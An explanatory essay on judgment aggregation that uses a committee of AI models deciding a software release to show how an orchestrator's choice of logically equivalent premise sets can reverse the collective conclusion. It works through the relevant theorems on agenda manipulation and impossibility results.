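# How the choice of premises can reverse a model committee's conclusion

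## Premise-based voting and the choice it leaves open

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of answers. Lawyers, philosophers and economists developed the subject with courts, expert panels and legislatures in mind. Computer scientists took it up later because software agents that work together face the same task. These agents' joint decisions include what to believe, which goal to pursue and how to divide the work (Slavkovik, 2016, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*).

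A committee of AI models is a group of this kind. An *orchestrator*, which can be a model, a program or a person, splits a task into smaller questions, sends them to several models, the *members*, and combines their answers. For some patterns of judgments among the members, the final answer depends on which smaller questions the orchestrator asked, even if the members' judgments stay the same.

### Three models and a software release

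Suppose a committee of three models must decide whether to release a new version of a program. Company policy allows the release exactly when the program is secure and its output is correct. Member 1 judges the program secure and its output correct. Member 2 judges the program secure but its output wrong. Member 3 judges the output correct but finds a security hole.

| | Secure (p) | Correct (q) | May ship (c) |
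|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

No member has made a logical mistake, since each of the three upper rows is consistent with the policy. The bottom row is inconsistent with it, because majorities judge that the program is secure and that its output is correct, but a majority also votes against shipping it.

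A *proposition* is a statement that a member can accept or reject, and the example has three of them, p, q and c. Together with their negations they form the *agenda*, the set of propositions on which the committee forms judgments. The *connection rule* is the logical link between them: c is true exactly when p and q are both true. (Some theorists put the connection rule on the agenda too, because members can disagree about it. Here all three members accept it.)

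Three yes-or-no answers allow eight combinations, but only four satisfy the connection rule: secure, correct and fit to ship; only secure; only correct; or none of the three. Each of these four is a *world*, a complete and consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition at issue. The *profile* is the list of all members' judgments on these propositions, shown here in the three upper rows. Each of those rows matches a world, but the majority row does not.

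The *conclusion* is the proposition whose collective answer matters, here c. The *premise set* contains the propositions the committee votes on and uses to derive the rest, here p and q. The committee can reach a decision in two obvious ways.

Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee takes a single majority vote, on c, and forms no collective view about p or q. The vote goes 2 to 1 against, so the release is held back. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the committee takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion from the results. Both premises pass, so c follows and the release ships. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, describes the same pattern in a university committee that should grant tenure exactly when a candidate excels in both teaching and research. Given the same three opinions, the candidate gets tenure under the premise-based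 procedure but not under the conclusion-based one.

The premises pass but the conclusion fails because the majorities for p and q share only one member. Members 1 and 2 accept p, members 1 and 3 accept q, and member 1's vote alone cannot carry c. The philosopher Philip Pettit noted in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) that this conflict arises in a group of any size, and with any number of premises, whenever each premise has a majority but the members who accept all of them are a minority.

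With three members and four worlds there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. The procedures give different results in six of them, or about 9 per cent, because there are six ways of assigning the table's three upper rows to the members, one each. For large committees List puts the share near 25 per cent. If every member is equally likely to hold each of the four worlds, p and q both win majorities in about a quarter of cases, but only around a quarter of the members accept c, so a large committee almost always votes c down.

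Equal likelihood is an artificial assumption, and the figure depends heavily on it. If one treats every probability distribution over the four worlds as equally plausible instead, List's limit falls to 12.5 per cent. Under other assumptions, the figure can approach 100 per cent. If each member independently accepts each premise with probability 0.6, then in a large committee about 60 per cent accept p, about 60 per cent accept q, and only about 36 per cent accept both, so the two procedures almost certainly reach different conclusions. The same holds for any probability between 0.5 and roughly 0.71 (the square root of one half), and with four premises the upper end of the range rises to 0.84. But if there is even one premise that each member is more likely than not to reject, the disagreement disappears as the committee grows, because both procedures then reject the conclusion.

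If the connection rule uses "or" instead of "and", premise-based voting can also do the opposite and reject a conclusion that every member accepts. List borrows an example from Pettit in which three judges must order a retrial if at least one of three procedural flaws occurred: inadmissible evidence, a forced confession, or some other breach of due process. Each judge finds exactly one flaw, and each finds a different one, so all three want a retrial. But each flaw loses 2 to 1, so under the premise-based procedure the court finds no flaw and lets the trial stand.

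### From courts to groups in general

The problem came out of work by two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, on appellate courts, where several judges decide a case together. Such a court can count the judges' votes on the outcome, or it can count their votes on each issue and then combine the results. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, called the clash between these two methods the doctrinal paradox. Their standard illustration is a contract dispute in which the defendant owes compensation if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, and each of the other two finds only one, so the votes follow the same pattern as in the release table. Later writers usually trace the paradox to the pair's 1986 article, but Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation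 Theory*, corrects this, tracing it to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone.

Kornhauser and Sager did not think that either method was right for every case. They proposed a "metavote", in which the judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on which to use. The metavote does not settle which issues the judges vote on, but a court seldom needs to ask, because, as Mongin puts it, legal doctrine both fixes the issues that a case presents and translates decisions on those issues into a decision on the case.

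Pettit extended the problem beyond courts. In his example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so exactly when the danger is serious and the protection would work. He renamed the problem the discursive dilemma. He chose "discursive" because any group that bases its judgments on reasons can face it, whether or not the group shares a legal doctrine, and "dilemma" because each way of resolving it has a drawback. The release committee can follow the majority on the conclusion and reject a release even though, for each condition, a majority judges that it holds, or it can follow the majorities on the premises and ship a release that two of its three members would have held back.

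List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then generalized the example by proving that no systematic method of combining judgments solves all problems of this type. A large technical literature followed. Kornhauser and Sager also came to accept the wider scope. In *The Many as One* (2004), they suggested speaking of "reasons" and "outcomes" where they had once written "issues" and "cases".

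Many authors use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably. Mongin objects, with some justice. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods over one decision. The discursive dilemma, as the technical literature defined it, is a profile of consistent individual judgments whose majority judgments contradict one another. This second formulation made general theorems possible, but it treats all propositions alike and so loses the difference between a premise and a conclusion. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) restored the difference by marking some of the agenda's propositions as premises, which makes it possible to ask who chose them.

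### The procedure as an algorithm

The premise-based procedure can be written as a short program with three inputs: the profile, the premise set and the connection rule.

1. For each premise, count the members who accept it.
2. If more than half accept it, record the premise as true; otherwise record it as false.
3. Apply the connection rule to the recorded premises and deduce the conclusion.
4. Output the conclusion, together with the recorded premises as its reasons.

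*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) defines the same procedure in symbols. For an odd number n of members, let Δ be the set of premises, plain or negated, that at least (n + 1)/2 members accept. The outcome is Δ plus every conclusion that follows logically from Δ. In the release example, Δ = {p, q} and the outcome is {p, q, c}.

Premise-based voting gives consistent and complete answers under two conditions. First, the majority answers to the premises must never contradict one another. Logically independent premises such as p and q meet this condition because all four combinations of answers are possible. If the orchestrator put p, q and "p and q" to the vote as three separate premises, the contradiction in the table's bottom row would return. Second, every combination of answers to the premises must determine the conclusion, or the committee may not reach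 one. Both conditions hold when the premises are the elementary propositions from which all the others are built, and Endriss and colleagues show that a computer can then find the outcome quickly even for large agendas. They also study a procedure that selects the consistent set of answers closest to all the members' judgments taken together, but it is far harder to compute.

The members supply only part of one of the three inputs, since step 1 uses only their answers on the premises. An orchestrator that sends out only p and q gets no report that two of the three members would have refused the release.

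The premise set and the connection rule come from outside the voting procedure, and in the classic examples their source is so familiar that it hardly looks like a choice. Contract law supplies validity and breach, and the university's rules supply teaching and research. In Pettit's example, the employees have agreed beforehand on the two questions that matter, and the chairperson only takes a show of hands on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. A committee of AI models has no such doctrine unless someone writes one, and in practice the orchestrator often writes the questions.

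The formal theory does little to restrict the choice of premises. Endriss and colleagues define the procedure for an agenda already divided into premises and conclusions. Dietrich and Mongin let any non-empty part of the agenda serve as the premise set, provided it contains the negation of each of its members, and they give an example of how odd the result can be. Applied to the release, their example has the committee vote on p, q and c as premises and deduce from the results whether the connection rule holds. All three majority results stand: secure, correct, may not ship. The committee must then conclude that company policy does not link shipping to security and correctness, although every member accepts that it does. No sensible person would run a release decision this way, but this choice of premises has changed the answer on c from yes to no. The definition of the procedure does not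 rule the choice out; that takes common sense about which propositions are reasons for which others.

Choosing the premises differs from three other ways of steering a committee. A member may vote insincerely. If member 2, who opposes the release, falsely denies that the program is secure, p fails 2 to 1 and so does c, as List describes for a member of the tenure committee. Someone may control the order of the questions, which matters when earlier decisions bind later ones, as List showed in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004). Or someone may persuade a member before the vote, so that it sincerely holds a different judgment.

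An orchestrator that picks the premises can flip the committee's answer on the release even if every member answers truthfully, in any order, and without hearing any arguments. It can do this by replacing p and q with two other questions that together settle exactly the same facts.

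## How a different set of premises reverses the conclusion

The new set of premises keeps the question of whether the program is secure (p) but replaces the question of whether its output is correct (q). The orchestrator instead asks whether p and q have the same truth value (r), meaning that the program is either good on both counts or bad on both. Each member can answer this from its existing judgments. Member 1 accepts both p and q, so it accepts r. Members 2 and 3 each accept one and reject the other, so they reject r.

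| | Secure (p) | Correct (q) | Same truth value (r) | May ship (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the committee votes on p and r instead, the majority accepts p and rejects r. Rejecting r means that p and q differ in truth value, so if the program is secure, its output must be wrong. Then q is false, c is also false, and the committee holds the release back. When the premises were p and q, the same members approved the release. This is a *reversal*, in which the collective conclusion changes because the premise set changes, while the profile stays fixed.

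The new questions provide as much information as the old ones. A member's answers on p and r determine its answer on q, and its answers on p and q determine its answer on r. A premise set *settles* a proposition if every consistent set of answers to the premises either implies the proposition or implies its negation. *Equivalent premise sets* settle exactly the same propositions, as {p, q} and {p, r} do.

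Members 2 and 3 both answer no to r, member 2 because it classified the output as wrong and member 3 because it classified the program as insecure. The orchestrator counts the two noes without their reasons, then combines them with the majority for p as though both members had classified the output as wrong.

The orchestrator could also ask about q and r. Then q passes and r fails, so the committee concludes that the program is insecure and again holds it back, this time for the opposite reason.

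| Premise set | Majority answers | Resulting world | Release | Member who holds this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | Yes, yes | Secure and correct | Ships | Member 1 |
| {p, r} | Yes, no | Only secure | Held back | Member 2 |
| {q, r} | Yes, no | Only correct | Held back | Member 3 |

### Three ways to ask about four worlds

For two yes-or-no questions, there are no other equivalent sets of logically independent premises. With k independent premises there are 2ᵏ combinations of answers, so telling four worlds apart takes exactly two premises, with one combination for each world. Each premise is therefore true in two of the worlds and false in the other two.

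Four worlds split into two pairs in only three ways. The proposition p separates the two worlds in which the program is secure from the two in which it is not. The proposition q does the same for correctness. The proposition r puts "both" and "neither" on one side and "only secure" and "only correct" on the other. Any two of these splits identify a single world, which gives the three premise sets in the table. (Asking whether the program is insecure, instead of secure, swaps yes and no but makes no difference to a majority vote among an odd number of members, so it does not count as a new premise set.)

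If the majority judgments on p, q and r are consistent, some world fits all three, and every premise set leads to that world. If the judgments are inconsistent, the three premise sets lead to three different worlds. If {p, q} and {p, r} led to the same world, for example, that world would fit all three judgments, so the judgments would be consistent. The same argument works for the other two pairs of premise sets.

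How often does this happen? Suppose again that each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four worlds, which gives 64 equally likely profiles:

- In 4 profiles all three members hold the same world.
- In 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 profiles exactly two members share a world. There are four choices for the shared world, three for the remaining member's world, and three for which member that is.
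- In 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 profiles the members hold three different worlds.

In the first 40 profiles, the members who share a world outvote any dissenter on every question, so the majority judgments are consistent. In the other 24, the majority judgments are always inconsistent, because each member holds a different world and exactly one world has no supporter. On each question, only one member's world gives the same answer as the unsupported world, and the other two members outvote that member. The majority therefore gives the opposite of the unsupported world's answers on all three questions. But every world makes an odd number of the propositions p, q and r true (all three if the program is secure and correct, and exactly one otherwise). Reversing all three answers makes an even number true, which no world allows. The premise sets therefore lead to different worlds in 24 of 64 cases, or 37.5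 per cent.

Each of the three resulting worlds disagrees with the missing one on both of the premises the committee voted on, so they must be the three worlds that the members hold. By choosing the premise set, the orchestrator chooses which member's world the committee adopts.

This does not always affect the release, since c is true only in the world where the program is both secure and correct. That world is missing from 6 of the 24 profiles, and there the committee rejects the release under every premise set, though for different reasons. In the other 18 profiles, the committee accepts c under one premise set and rejects it under two. The orchestrator can therefore switch the decision in 18 of 64 cases, or 28.1 per cent.

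Comparing premise-based voting on p and q with a direct vote on c would reveal only six of these 18 cases. In the other 12, both methods reject the release, but voting on a different premise set accepts it. For example, suppose one member judges the program secure and correct, another judges it correct but not secure, and the third judges it neither. The members reject p, that the program is secure, by 2 to 1, and they reject c by the same margin in a direct vote. But they accept q by 2 to 1, and they also accept r, with the first and third members in favor. Together, q and r imply that the program is secure and correct, so the committee approves the release.

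Under the same assumption, the shares rise with the size of the committee. In a very large committee, the majorities on p, q and r behave like three independent coin tosses. Four of the eight possible results are inconsistent, and three of the eight allow the orchestrator to switch c by moving between equivalent premise sets, so the shares approach 50 and 37.5 per cent. The assumption that all worlds are equally likely is as artificial here as in List's figures. The shares for a three-member committee depend on the probability that no two members agree completely, which could be far lower if the members tend to make similar judgements.

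### When the premises make no difference

Two facts about the limits of the orchestrator's power hold for any connection rule, any number of premises and any odd number of members.

Suppose two premise sets, A and B, each settle the conclusion. They can give opposite answers only if the majority judgments on all the premises in A and B are jointly inconsistent. If those judgments were consistent, they would all be true in some possible world. Since A settles the conclusion, the answer derived from A would also be true in that world. The same is true of the answer derived from B, so the two answers would agree.

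The familiar clash between premise-based and conclusion-based voting is an example of this, with {p, q} as one premise set and {c} as the other. The converse is false. In the six profiles where no one supports the release, the majority judgments contradict one another, but every equivalent premise set leads to the rejection of c.

The other fact is that the choice of premises cannot change the conclusion if more than half of the members share one complete world. These members all answer any question the orchestrator might ask in the way that fits their world. Every majority judgment therefore fits that world, and so does every conclusion derived from such judgments.

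The members have to agree on everything, including their reasons, to rule out a reversal. Members 2 and 3 form a majority against the release, but one objects to the output and the other is concerned about security, so the orchestrator can reverse the conclusion by choosing which premises the committee votes on.

In larger committees the three equivalent premise sets can agree even without such a majority. Suppose two of five members judge the program secure and correct, and the other three each hold a different one of the remaining worlds. Then p, q and r all pass 3 to 2, so all three premise sets lead to shipping the release. But only two members support c, so an orchestrator that may also put c directly to the vote can still block the release.

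### Which way the answer moves

In all 18 switchable profiles, a direct vote rejects the release and one premise set accepts it. A result in Masaki Miyashita's *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (2017) explains why the opposite never happens. It applies to connection rules under which accepting more premises can never turn a yes into a no, and to voting methods that give no single member a veto. Under these conditions, premise-based voting accepts every conclusion that a direct vote accepts if and only if the connection rule is *conjunctive*, meaning that the conclusion requires all of the relevant premises. It rejects every conclusion that a direct vote rejects if and only if the rule is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of the relevant premises is enough.

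Under an "and" rule, every member who accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise, so each premise gets at least as many votes as the conclusion would. If the conclusion would win a direct vote, all the premises pass too. Premise-based voting can therefore turn a majority no into a yes, but not a majority yes into a no. Under an "or" rule, every member who accepts any premise also accepts the conclusion. If the conclusion would lose a direct vote, every premise loses too, so premise-based voting can only turn a majority yes into a no. This happens in Pettit's retrial case, where three judges each find a different flaw and premise-based voting turns their unanimous yes into a no.

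For the other direction, suppose the rule is not conjunctive. Then two combinations of premises each suffice for the conclusion, although the premises they share do not. Suppose also that a majority of the members is made up of two groups, neither of them a majority. One group accepts only the premises in the first combination, the other accepts only those in the second, and everyone else rejects everything. A majority then accepts the conclusion. But a premise passes only if both groups accept it, so only the shared premises pass, and a committee that votes on the premises rejects the conclusion.

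The release requires both premises to be true in each of the three equivalent premise sets. If p and r are both true, so is q, which means c is true exactly when p and r are both true. The same holds for q and r. Switching among these sets can therefore produce a yes against the majority but never a no against it, so an orchestrator that wants to stop the release can do no better than a direct vote on c.

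Miyashita also describes the bias in terms of errors. Under an "and" rule, premise-based voting is less likely than a direct vote to reject a true conclusion and more likely to accept a false one. A committee that decided releases this way would hold back fewer good versions and ship more flawed ones. This is true however accurate the members are, because in every profile where a direct vote accepts the conclusion, premise-based voting accepts it too.

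When a rule is neither conjunctive nor disjunctive, voting on the premises can change the answer in either direction. Miyashita's example is an election decided on three criteria, where each of five voters prefers the party that does better on at least two. Suppose three voters each favour party A on a different pair of criteria, and the other two favour party B on all three. Party A wins the direct vote three to two, but only two voters favour it on each criterion, so voting on each criterion separately elects B. If every voter reverses their judgments, party A loses the direct vote but wins on every criterion. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

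In the published version of the paper, *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, Miyashita (2021) concludes that someone who sets the questions but can't change the voting rule may still influence the result through the choice of propositions, and that in some situations one choice is better for that purpose whatever the members think. Miyashita's companion paper, *Agenda Manipulation Under Doctrinal Paradox*, examines which choices are the most extreme.

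Suppose a conclusion is built from simple propositions using only "and" and "or". Someone who wants a yes can rewrite it as "or" statements joined by "and", then have the committee vote on each "or" statement. Someone who wants a no can instead rewrite it as "and" statements joined by "or", then have the committee vote on each "and" statement.

Suppose company policy also makes an exception for emergency fixes, so a release may ship if it is both secure and correct, or if it is an emergency fix. One member thinks the release is an emergency fix, another thinks it is secure, and the third thinks it is correct, but none of them thinks it is more than one of these. Only the first member would ship it, and each of the three premises fails 2 to 1, so the committee rejects the release whether it votes on the release directly or on each premise. But the same policy can be written as two premises,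 that the release is secure or an emergency fix, and that it is correct or an emergency fix. If the committee votes on these instead, each passes 2 to 1 and the release ships.

No other premise set built with "and" and "or" can produce a yes where this one produces a no. Suppose another set leads to a yes. The premises that passed in that set jointly imply the conclusion, so they also imply the statement "secure or an emergency fix". If the program is neither secure nor an emergency fix but everything else is favourable, that statement is false, so at least one of the premises that passed must be false too. A premise built only with "and" and "or" can't become true when fewer things are favourable, so this premise is false whenever the statement is false. Everyone who accepts the premise therefore accepts the statement, and since the premise has a majority, the statement does too. The same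 argument covers "correct or an emergency fix", so this set also leads to a yes.

But an orchestrator can also use premises that can't be built from p and q with "and" and "or" alone. One example is r, the premise that p and q have the same truth value. If a program that was neither secure nor correct becomes one of the two, r goes from true to false, which can't happen to a premise built only with "and" and "or". In the original release problem, p and q are the premises most favourable to release that "and" and "or" allow. Suppose one member finds the program secure and correct, one finds it only correct, and one finds it neither. The committee rejects the release if it votes on p and q, but accepts it if it votes on q and r.

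### Overruling a unanimous committee

With two independent premises, the committee never adopts a pair of answers that no member gave. If each winning answer has the support of more than half the members, at least one member gave both. So voting on two premises can't reverse a conclusion that the members reached unanimously.

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused harm through that negligence.

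| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Each judge denies a different premise, so all three oppose damages. But a majority accepts each premise, so the defendant has to pay under the premise-based procedure. The orchestrator of such a panel could avoid this result by asking about duty and then asking, as a single question, whether the defendant was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Only judge 2 accepts this merged premise, so the panel would deny damages.

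Nehring's more general remedy for "and" rules is to raise the number of votes a premise needs. With K premises, each should pass only if more than a fraction 1 − 1/K of the members accept it. A premise that passes then has fewer than 1/K of the members against it. If all K premises pass, the rejections add up to fewer than one per member. At least one member has therefore rejected no premise and accepts the conclusion, so the committee can't have been unanimous against it.

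This threshold is an ordinary majority for two premises, more than two thirds for three, and more than 90 per cent for ten. On a panel of three judges, more than two thirds means all three, so any judge can block damages by denying a single premise.

This protection guarantees only that at least one member supports the conclusion. Suppose ten members vote on three premises, and a different three members reject each premise. Every premise passes with 70 per cent, above the two-thirds threshold. Nine of the ten members reject the conclusion, but the procedure accepts it.

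A threshold above one half also makes the wording of the questions matter. Suppose the orchestrator asks the judges whether the defendant had no duty, whether he took proper care, and whether the harm had some other cause, and treats each statement as false unless it reaches the threshold. Only one judge in three accepts each statement, so all three fail, and the panel awards damages even though every judge would refuse them. For the threshold to work, someone has to decide which side of each question needs the supermajority.

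The right threshold also depends on the connection rule. In the retrial case, where one flaw is enough, a two-thirds threshold makes it even harder to recognise a flaw, and the court still refuses the retrial that all three judges want. An "or" rule needs a low threshold. If the conclusion requires at least two of three premises, majority voting never overrules a unanimous committee. But no threshold works if there are four or more premises and the conclusion requires more than one but not all of them. Nehring shows that every method of voting premise by premise then overrules a unanimous committee for some profile, unless it makes one member a dictator.

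Economists usually hold that if everyone in a group prefers one outcome to another, the group should choose it, a requirement called the Pareto principle. Nehring argues that the principle is compelling when members share a self-interest in the outcome and much weaker when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. A release committee that must justify its decisions to others is arguably more like a panel of judges, so it may have less reason to follow its members' unanimous view. But if it overruled that view, it would have to defend a release that none of its members would have approved.

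### Reframing a problem and changing it

The economist Franz Dietrich used equivalent premise sets to distinguish two kinds of manipulation. In *Judgment aggregation* (2006), he imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps over whether the country can afford a budget deficit (a) and whether education spending should rise (b). The first camp accepts both. The second thinks the deficit is affordable but opposes the spending increase, and the third rejects both.

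| | Deficit affordable (a) | Raise spending (b) | If a, then b | a and b have the same truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camp 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Camp 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

(Camp 3 accepts "if a, then b" because, in standard logic, a statement of this form is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false.)

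If the cabinet votes on a and b, it accepts the deficit and rejects the spending. An agenda setter who wants the spending can replace b with "if a, then b". The cabinet then accepts both a and "if a, then b" by two-thirds majorities, and together they imply b. This replacement is risky because the cabinet would have reached no decision on spending if it had rejected a and accepted "if a, then b". A safer replacement is "a and b have the same truth value", which settles b however the votes turn out. This proposition also passes, so the cabinet raises spending although two thirds of its members oppose it.

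Dietrich calls this last move *logical agenda manipulation*. It doesn't change the agenda's *scope*, the set of all propositions that the agenda settles. It reverses the decision as surely as a change of subject would, though Dietrich observes that it might look mild because it only puts the same problem into different logical terms.

The cabinet's problem has the same structure as the release problem, with a and b in place of p and q, but its conclusion is easier to reverse. Shipping is right in one of four worlds, whereas b is true in two of them. If three members believe they are in three different worlds, b is true in at least one of those worlds and false in at least one. The agenda setter can therefore switch b in all 24 profiles with inconsistent majorities, compared with 18 for the release. The switch can also go either way, because deriving b from a and "the same truth value" is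 neither an "and" rule nor an "or" rule. The cabinet turned a majority no on b into a yes, while the release committee, voting on p and r, turned a majority yes on the program's correctness into a no.

The second example comes from Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016). The board of a central bank is about to vote on whether prices will rise. Its chair wants the board to say that they will, but he knows that two of the three members think they won't. So he replaces the question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. One member expects both growth and inflation, another expects neither, and the third expects growth without inflation. Each new proposition passes 2 to 1, and together they commit the board to forecasting that prices will rise.

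The board members hold the same three combinations of views as the three camps in the cabinet, but the agenda setter starts from a different problem. The cabinet was already considering both the deficit and the spending, and the safer replacement covered only those. The board was considering only inflation until the chair brought in growth. His new agenda settles propositions about growth that the old one left open, and for some votes it would have left inflation undecided. By the same standard, moving from p and q to a direct vote on c changes the problem, since a vote on c alone can leave open whether the program is secure.

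The bank example also shows that a majority's shared view is safe only if its members agree on every proposition the orchestrator can bring in. On the original agenda, two of the three board members agreed completely that prices would not rise, but this did not help them because they disagreed about growth.

In both papers, Dietrich assumes that each member judges a proposition the same way whatever else is on the agenda. He notes that if framing changed members' judgments, there would be more ways to manipulate the result. He also points out that agenda setters usually work within limits, and may be able to reframe a decision but not change its topic. A ban on new topics would have stopped the bank's chair, but it would not have stopped anyone in the cabinet from asking whether a and b have the same truth value.

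## What the theorems say about avoiding the dependence

In every reversal so far, the committee took a majority vote on each premise. Majority voting is one *aggregation rule*, a method that turns any profile into collective answers to the propositions on the agenda. Under another rule, the orchestrator might gain nothing by switching between equivalent premise sets. Whether such a rule exists depends on what other conditions it must meet.

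### Counting only a world's own supporters

In the 2006 article that contains the cabinet example, Dietrich proposed a condition called *independence on states of the world*. Under this condition, whether the committee adopts a given world depends only on which members hold it, not on which worlds the other members hold.

Premise-based voting violates the condition. In the original release profile, only member 1 votes that the program is both secure and correct, and the committee adopts that world because members 2 and 3 each supply the missing vote for one premise. If member 2 instead voted against both premises, member 1 would still be the only member voting for both, but p would fail and the committee would hold the release back.

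A rule that meets the condition prevents reversals between equivalent premise sets. The sets {p, q} and {p, r} distinguish the same four worlds, and each member supports the same world whichever set it answers. If the committee judges each world only by which members support it, and uses the same method for both sets, it adopts the same world both times. That world determines the conclusion, so the conclusion stays the same.

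Dietrich's theorem shows that, under the conditions below, a rule satisfies independence on states of the world if and only if it is *dictatorial*, meaning that the committee always adopts one fixed member's world. The rule must handle every profile of consistent and complete judgments, always return consistent and complete answers, and not return the same answers for every profile. The agenda must contain at least two propositions that are not trivially related, meaning that neither is always true or always false, and neither is equivalent to the other or to its negation.

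The proof first shows that a winning world still wins if it gains a supporter. Suppose the committee adopts "only secure" while member 2 holds "both", and member 2 then switches to "only secure". The switch changes the support for these two worlds alone, so the committee can't move to a third. Now suppose it moved to "both". If member 2 held "only correct" instead, "only secure" would have the same supporters as before the switch, and "both" would have the same supporters as after it. The committee would then have to adopt two worlds, which it can't do, so it must stay with "only secure". A similar argument shows that a world held by every member must win, unless the rule ignores the members altogether.

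Now suppose all three members hold "both", so the committee adopts it, and we change their views one member at a time. We first move member 1 to "only secure". If the committee still adopts "both", we move member 1 to "only correct", which can't change that outcome because the same members still hold "both". We then do the same with members 2 and 3. The committee must stop adopting "both" at some point, because otherwise it would still adopt "both" when all three members held "only correct".

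Suppose the outcome changes when member 2 moves from "both" to "only secure". This move changes the support for those two worlds only, and the committee has abandoned "both", so it must have adopted "only secure". But member 1 now holds "only correct" and member 3 still holds "both", so the committee has adopted a world that only member 2 holds.

Because only a world's own supporters count, member 2 can impose this world whichever worlds the other members hold, even if some of them also support it. The same argument shows that every world has a member who can impose it. This must be the same member for every world, since two different members could impose two worlds at once. The argument needs at least three worlds. A single yes-or-no question has only two, and in that case majority voting among an odd number of members satisfies every condition.

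Dietrich also objected that independence requirements make each answer depend only on the votes on its own proposition, so a committee can't accept a conclusion because it has accepted the premises. He therefore suggested requiring independence only for the premises. This leads back to premise-based voting, which gives consistent answers when the premises are logically independent.

He proved that, when such premises settle the whole agenda and the number of members is odd, majority voting on each premise is the only rule that gives consistent and complete answers for every profile, treats all members alike, uses the same method for every premise and its negation, and never drops a premise because one more member accepts it. If members count equally, only the number of votes matters. If k votes out of n are enough to accept a premise, the remaining n − k can't be enough to accept its negation.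 Since an extra vote for a premise never causes it to be dropped, the threshold must fall at one half.

This is a good argument for majority voting once someone has fixed the premises. But {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r} all meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem supports majority voting on each pair equally, even though the results differ in 24 of the 64 profiles. The article leaves open how to determine the premises.

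### Three degrees of protection

In his 2016 article, Dietrich considered a setter who can choose among several agendas, each possibly with a different rule. He defined three guarantees that a committee might want.

- *Basic agenda-insensitivity* means that any proposition explicitly on two agendas gets the same answer under both.
- *Full agenda-insensitivity* extends this to every proposition that both agendas settle, even if its answer only follows from the answers to others.
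- *Focal agenda-insensitivity* covers the same propositions as the full version, but only where all the members accept them.

Only the full guarantee would stop the orchestrator from reversing the release decision by switching between {p, q} and {p, r}. The basic guarantee protects p, which passes 2 to 1 on both agendas, but it doesn't protect c, which the committee derives. The focal guarantee doesn't protect c either, because the members disagree about it.

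A committee has the basic guarantee exactly when its rules are *independent* and *coherent*. Independence means that the committee's answer to each proposition on the agenda depends only on the members' answers to that proposition. Coherence means that when the agenda grows, there is at least one way the members could answer the added questions that preserves the old outcome. The full guarantee requires stronger versions of both. Independence must hold for every proposition the agenda settles, and coherence must hold whenever a new agenda settles everything the old one did.

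The focal guarantee requires a different axiom. Assume that the committee adopts any complete set of judgments that all its members share, a condition called *unanimity preservation*. The focal guarantee then holds exactly when the rules *preserve implicit consensus*, meaning that they accept everything that the agenda settles and all members accept, even if nobody voted on it. Equivalently, the committee's answers must always match those of some member, though not always the same one. For example, if three members each think a different world is the right one, they all accept that the right world is one of those three, so the committee must choose among them.

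Combining these axioms with impossibility theorems gives the following results, in which an *issue* is a proposition together with its negation.

| Guarantee | Agendas on which it leaves only dictatorial rules |
|---|---|
| Basic, with unanimity preservation | Strongly connected agendas |
| Full | Agendas with more than one issue (a rule that ignores the members is also possible) |
| Basic and focal, with unanimity preservation | Agendas with more than two issues, unless they are nested |

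An agenda is *strongly connected* if it meets two conditions. First, a chain of implications leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use further propositions on the agenda as assumptions. Second, the agenda contains a contradictory set that has no superfluous members and becomes consistent if one negates two of its members. Pairwise comparisons of three or more options form such an agenda, and for them the first result reduces to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings.

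The agenda {p, q, c}, where c means "p and q", is not strongly connected, because no chain leads from a negative answer, such as "not secure", to a positive one. This allows a rule under which a proposition passes only if every member accepts it. Then c passes exactly when p and q both pass, so the answers never contradict one another, and each depends only on the votes on its own proposition.

In the release example, p, q and c all fail under this rule, so the committee finds the program neither secure nor correct, even though each of the three members judges it to be secure, correct or both. The rule avoids the first result in the table but violates implicit consensus. By the third result, every non-dictatorial rule that preserves unanimity on this agenda fails either the basic or the focal guarantee.

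Even the escape from the first result can fail, because Dietrich extends that result to any agenda contained in a strongly connected one that the setter could choose. Suppose the orchestrator may add r, "p and q have the same truth value", to the agenda of p, q and c. Then r is true if p and q are both false, and r and q together imply p. Chains of implication now run from negative answers to positive ones, and the four propositions together are strongly connected. The basic guarantee then forces a dictator on {p, q, c} as well.

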